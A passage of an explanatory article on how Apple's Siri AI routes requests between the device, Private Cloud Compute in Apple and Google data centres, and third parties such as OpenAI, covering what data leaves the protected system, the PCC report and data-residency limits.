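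According to Welch, Subramanya told reporters that Apple aimed to match each request to the model that gives "the best response at the lowest latency". Neither criterion depends on how private the request is. A question about a medical letter would go to a server if the server's answer was better, just as a question about football would.

Three requests show what this probably means in practice. The first is "Set a timer for ten minutes." The device can recognise the speech, work out what it means and start the timer without PCC.

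But Apple may still receive a record of the request. *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated 11 February 2026 and written for the old Siri, states that Apple stores transcripts of Siri interactions and may use them for up to two years to improve its products. Staff may review some of them, and Apple may keep those for longer. The transcripts carry a random identifier that changes several times an hour and is not tied to the user's Apple Account. In June, however, Federighi said of requests to the new system, "They're never stored. They're never accessible to anyone." Both statements can be true only if Apple stopped keeping transcripts for Siri AI. If it carried the old terms over, a transcript could reach Apple without passing through PCC, and none of PCC's protections would apply to it.

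The second request is to summarise a long mail thread, say 40 emails of 300 words each. Those 12,000 words may be too much for the small model on a phone. Dittmar and colleagues saw an older version of macOS send even a single email to PCC for a summary. The job takes a lot of reading but no tools, so it would most likely go to AFM 3 Cloud in one of Apple's own data centres.

Apple should not be able to read the thread, but its September terms allow it to collect the approximate size of the request and the reply, the feature used, and how long the request took. Apple might learn, for example, that somebody had a text of roughly 72 kilobytes (12,000 words at about six bytes per word) summarised in a few seconds. It says it cannot link this information to the user's account.

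The third request is "Book a table for Friday at the restaurant Anna recommended, and tell her the time." Siri has to find Anna's message, check when the restaurant is open, use a booking app and send a text. The index on the device would help Siri find the message, and what MacRumors calls the "app toolbox" would identify the app functions it needs. The request needs a model that uses tools, so Anna's message would probably go to AFM 3 Cloud Pro in a Google data centre, where PCC protects it while the model plans the steps. Once Siri carries out the plan, the booking company learns the user's name and the time of the dinner, the messaging service delivers the text to Anna, and a search service may learn the name of the restaurant.

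### What leaves the protected system

The table lists the main ways a user's data can go outside PCC. When a request stays inside PCC, Apple's own terms apply, and neither Apple nor Google should be able to read it.

| Route | What goes out | Who receives it | Whose terms apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without an account | The request, any attachments, time zone, country, language, device type, feature used and general location | OpenAI | Limits set out by Apple: no training, and no storage unless the law requires it |
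| ChatGPT with an account | The same | OpenAI | OpenAI's policies and the user's ChatGPT settings |
| An app that calls Google's hosted Gemini | Whatever the app sends | Google, and possibly the developer | Presumably the developer's and Google's |
| Some image and shape tools in Apple's apps | The same kinds of data as for ChatGPT without an account | Google Cloud or OpenAI | Limits set out by Apple: no training, and no storage unless the law requires it |
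| A web lookup | The search | Apple's Search service | Apple's separate terms for Search |
| An action in another company's app | What the action needs, such as a message and its recipient | The company behind the app | That company's |

**ChatGPT and other assistants.** The connection to ChatGPT is off until the user enables it. In *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* (December 2025), Apple promises to ask before sharing anything. Users can turn off this prompt, and a request that begins "Ask ChatGPT" goes straight to OpenAI. Apple hides the user's IP address but passes on the general location derived from it.

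OpenAI must not store a request or train on it if the user is not signed in to an account. If the user signs in, OpenAI may log the request, its attachments and the session history, and may use them for training. A paying subscriber who signs in for better answers could therefore have less privacy than someone who never registered. Even the stricter terms are only a contract, and the phone cannot check that OpenAI follows them.

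The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* reported in June that the test version of iOS 27 contained a framework for choosing between Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for Siri queries. Apple had not mentioned the framework in its presentation, but its September terms refer to "Apple Intelligence Extensions", so it seems to have released some form of it. Anyone who connected Gemini this way would presumably be choosing to send Google requests that it could read.

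**Apps.** Apple also lets developers use its own server model. According to Wombatech's *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute*, developers pay nothing and need no access keys, but each user has a daily limit. Only apps with fewer than 2 million downloads qualify. Developers of more popular apps must use the on-device model or another supplier, such as Google, whose hosted service offers none of PCC's guarantees. Two note-taking apps with the same "summarise" button could therefore give the same note very different privacy protections.

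**Google Cloud without PCC.** In July, a pop-up in some of Apple's own apps began asking users for permission to send data to Google Cloud, which caused some confusion. It appeared in Freeform, a whiteboard app, and in the shape-drawing tools of Apple's office apps. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* connected the pop-up with the expansion of PCC. Cult of Mac's *Apple just added a Google Cloud warning for your iPhone’s AI features* said, in effect, that it had nothing to do with Siri AI.

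Apple's later terms support Cult of Mac's account. Apple's *Pages & Privacy*, dated 17 November 2026, lists Google Cloud alongside OpenAI as a third party to which users choose to send content. Google "must not" train on that content, and must not store it unless the law requires it. Apple would not need such rules if Google were unable to read the data. So Google's cloud handles Apple users' data under two arrangements, one relying on a contract and the other on PCC's technical protections. Users see the pop-up for a drawing they send under the contract, but apparently not for an email that Siri sends to PCC in a Google data centre. That makes sense if the pop-up is meant to tell people who can read their data, but it will mislead anyone who uses it to judge where the data goes.

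In its September terms, Apple says that Apple Intelligence can "use Search to go out to the web" for up-to-date information, but refers readers to a separate page for what Search does with the data. Apple promises that PCC keeps nothing, but doesn't repeat that promise in the same terms for Search. Some searches could reveal a good deal about the user, such as a search for a drug that Siri found in their mail.

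When Siri acts in another company's app, that company's terms apply. With the old Siri, such an action could also expose data to Apple. The digital-rights group EFF noted that when a user dictated a WhatsApp message to Siri, the message and the recipient's phone number went to Apple's servers as well as WhatsApp's, and that researchers had confirmed this for the text of the message. WhatsApp's encryption could not prevent this, because Siri received the words before WhatsApp did. Siri AI would avoid the problem whenever the device handles the dictation itself.

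### What users can see and choose

Apple provides a log called the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report, under Privacy & Security in Settings. Users have to turn it on before they can export a file of requests. MacRumors' *iOS 18.1* describes the original version, which covered either the last 15 minutes or the last 7 days and produced a file that any text editor could open.

The current report covers requests that went to PCC, including those from an Apple Watch, and requests to any extensions the user has enabled. Of the three examples, the mail thread should appear in the report, but the timer should not, because it never left the device. The restaurant booking should appear only in part, because Apple's description of the report includes the model's work in PCC but mentions neither web searches nor the data that a booking app sends to its own company.

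Apple also does not say that the report distinguishes its own data centres from Google's. The phone has to check different hardware evidence for each, so it must be able to tell them apart, and Apple could presumably show users which one handled a request.

The report has also been unreliable. Before iOS 27, heise online's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* found that it stayed empty for many users, for unclear reasons. Apple warns that recent requests may be missing if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled. An empty report is therefore poor evidence that nothing left the phone. Simon's October tests of the released software don't settle the matter, because they covered the on-device model.

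Users have even less control over where a request goes. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a June thread on Apple's developer forum, someone asked whether an organisation could allow Apple Intelligence only on the device. An Apple product manager said there was no such setting, but organisations could turn off individual features that may use PCC or outside services. The manager also promised more controls for Siri AI in later test versions. Apple has not announced a way to let requests go to its own data centres but not to Google's. For now, the only sure way to keep a request on a phone is to take the phone offline, but then Siri can't answer harder requests.

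Turning off Apple Intelligence might not remove all of the new behaviour either. In another forum thread, *Siri shows contextual and “Siri AI” behaviour independently of Apple Intelligence activation*, a tester described Siri following a conversation over several turns even though Apple Intelligence was not fully enabled. This is one person's report on an unfinished version, and it doesn't show that any data went to a server.

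### The country where the data is processed

The companies have not named the Google Cloud regions that PCC uses, so a user in Madrid who asks a Mac to plan a trip can't find out whether the request stays in Europe. Apple says in its Mac guide that PCC "isn't available in all regions", but this refers to where people can use the service, not where the servers are.

Banks, hospitals and public authorities often have to know where their data is processed, because their rules may forbid sending certain records abroad. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked Apple in June how users could learn where PCC had processed a request, and whether Apple documented the countries involved or would commit to keeping data in one region. The developer also asked whether the original guarantees held on every vendor's hardware. Apple had already answered that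 last question in its security post, where it stated that the requirements were unchanged. In June, the thread showed no reply from Apple to the questions about location.

A commitment to process requests in a particular region would be hard to combine with PCC's design. Apple deliberately avoids knowing who sent a request, so it could not choose a data centre based on the customer's contract. The phone could attach a label such as "Germany only" to the request. But if only one bank in a small country used such a label, an intruder at the load balancer could recognise the bank's requests and direct them to a compromised node, which non-targetability is supposed to prevent. A region as large as the EU would be much safer, because millions of people would share the label. Until Apple offers a regional commitment, an organisation that must keep its data in one country has to turn off the features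 that may use PCC.
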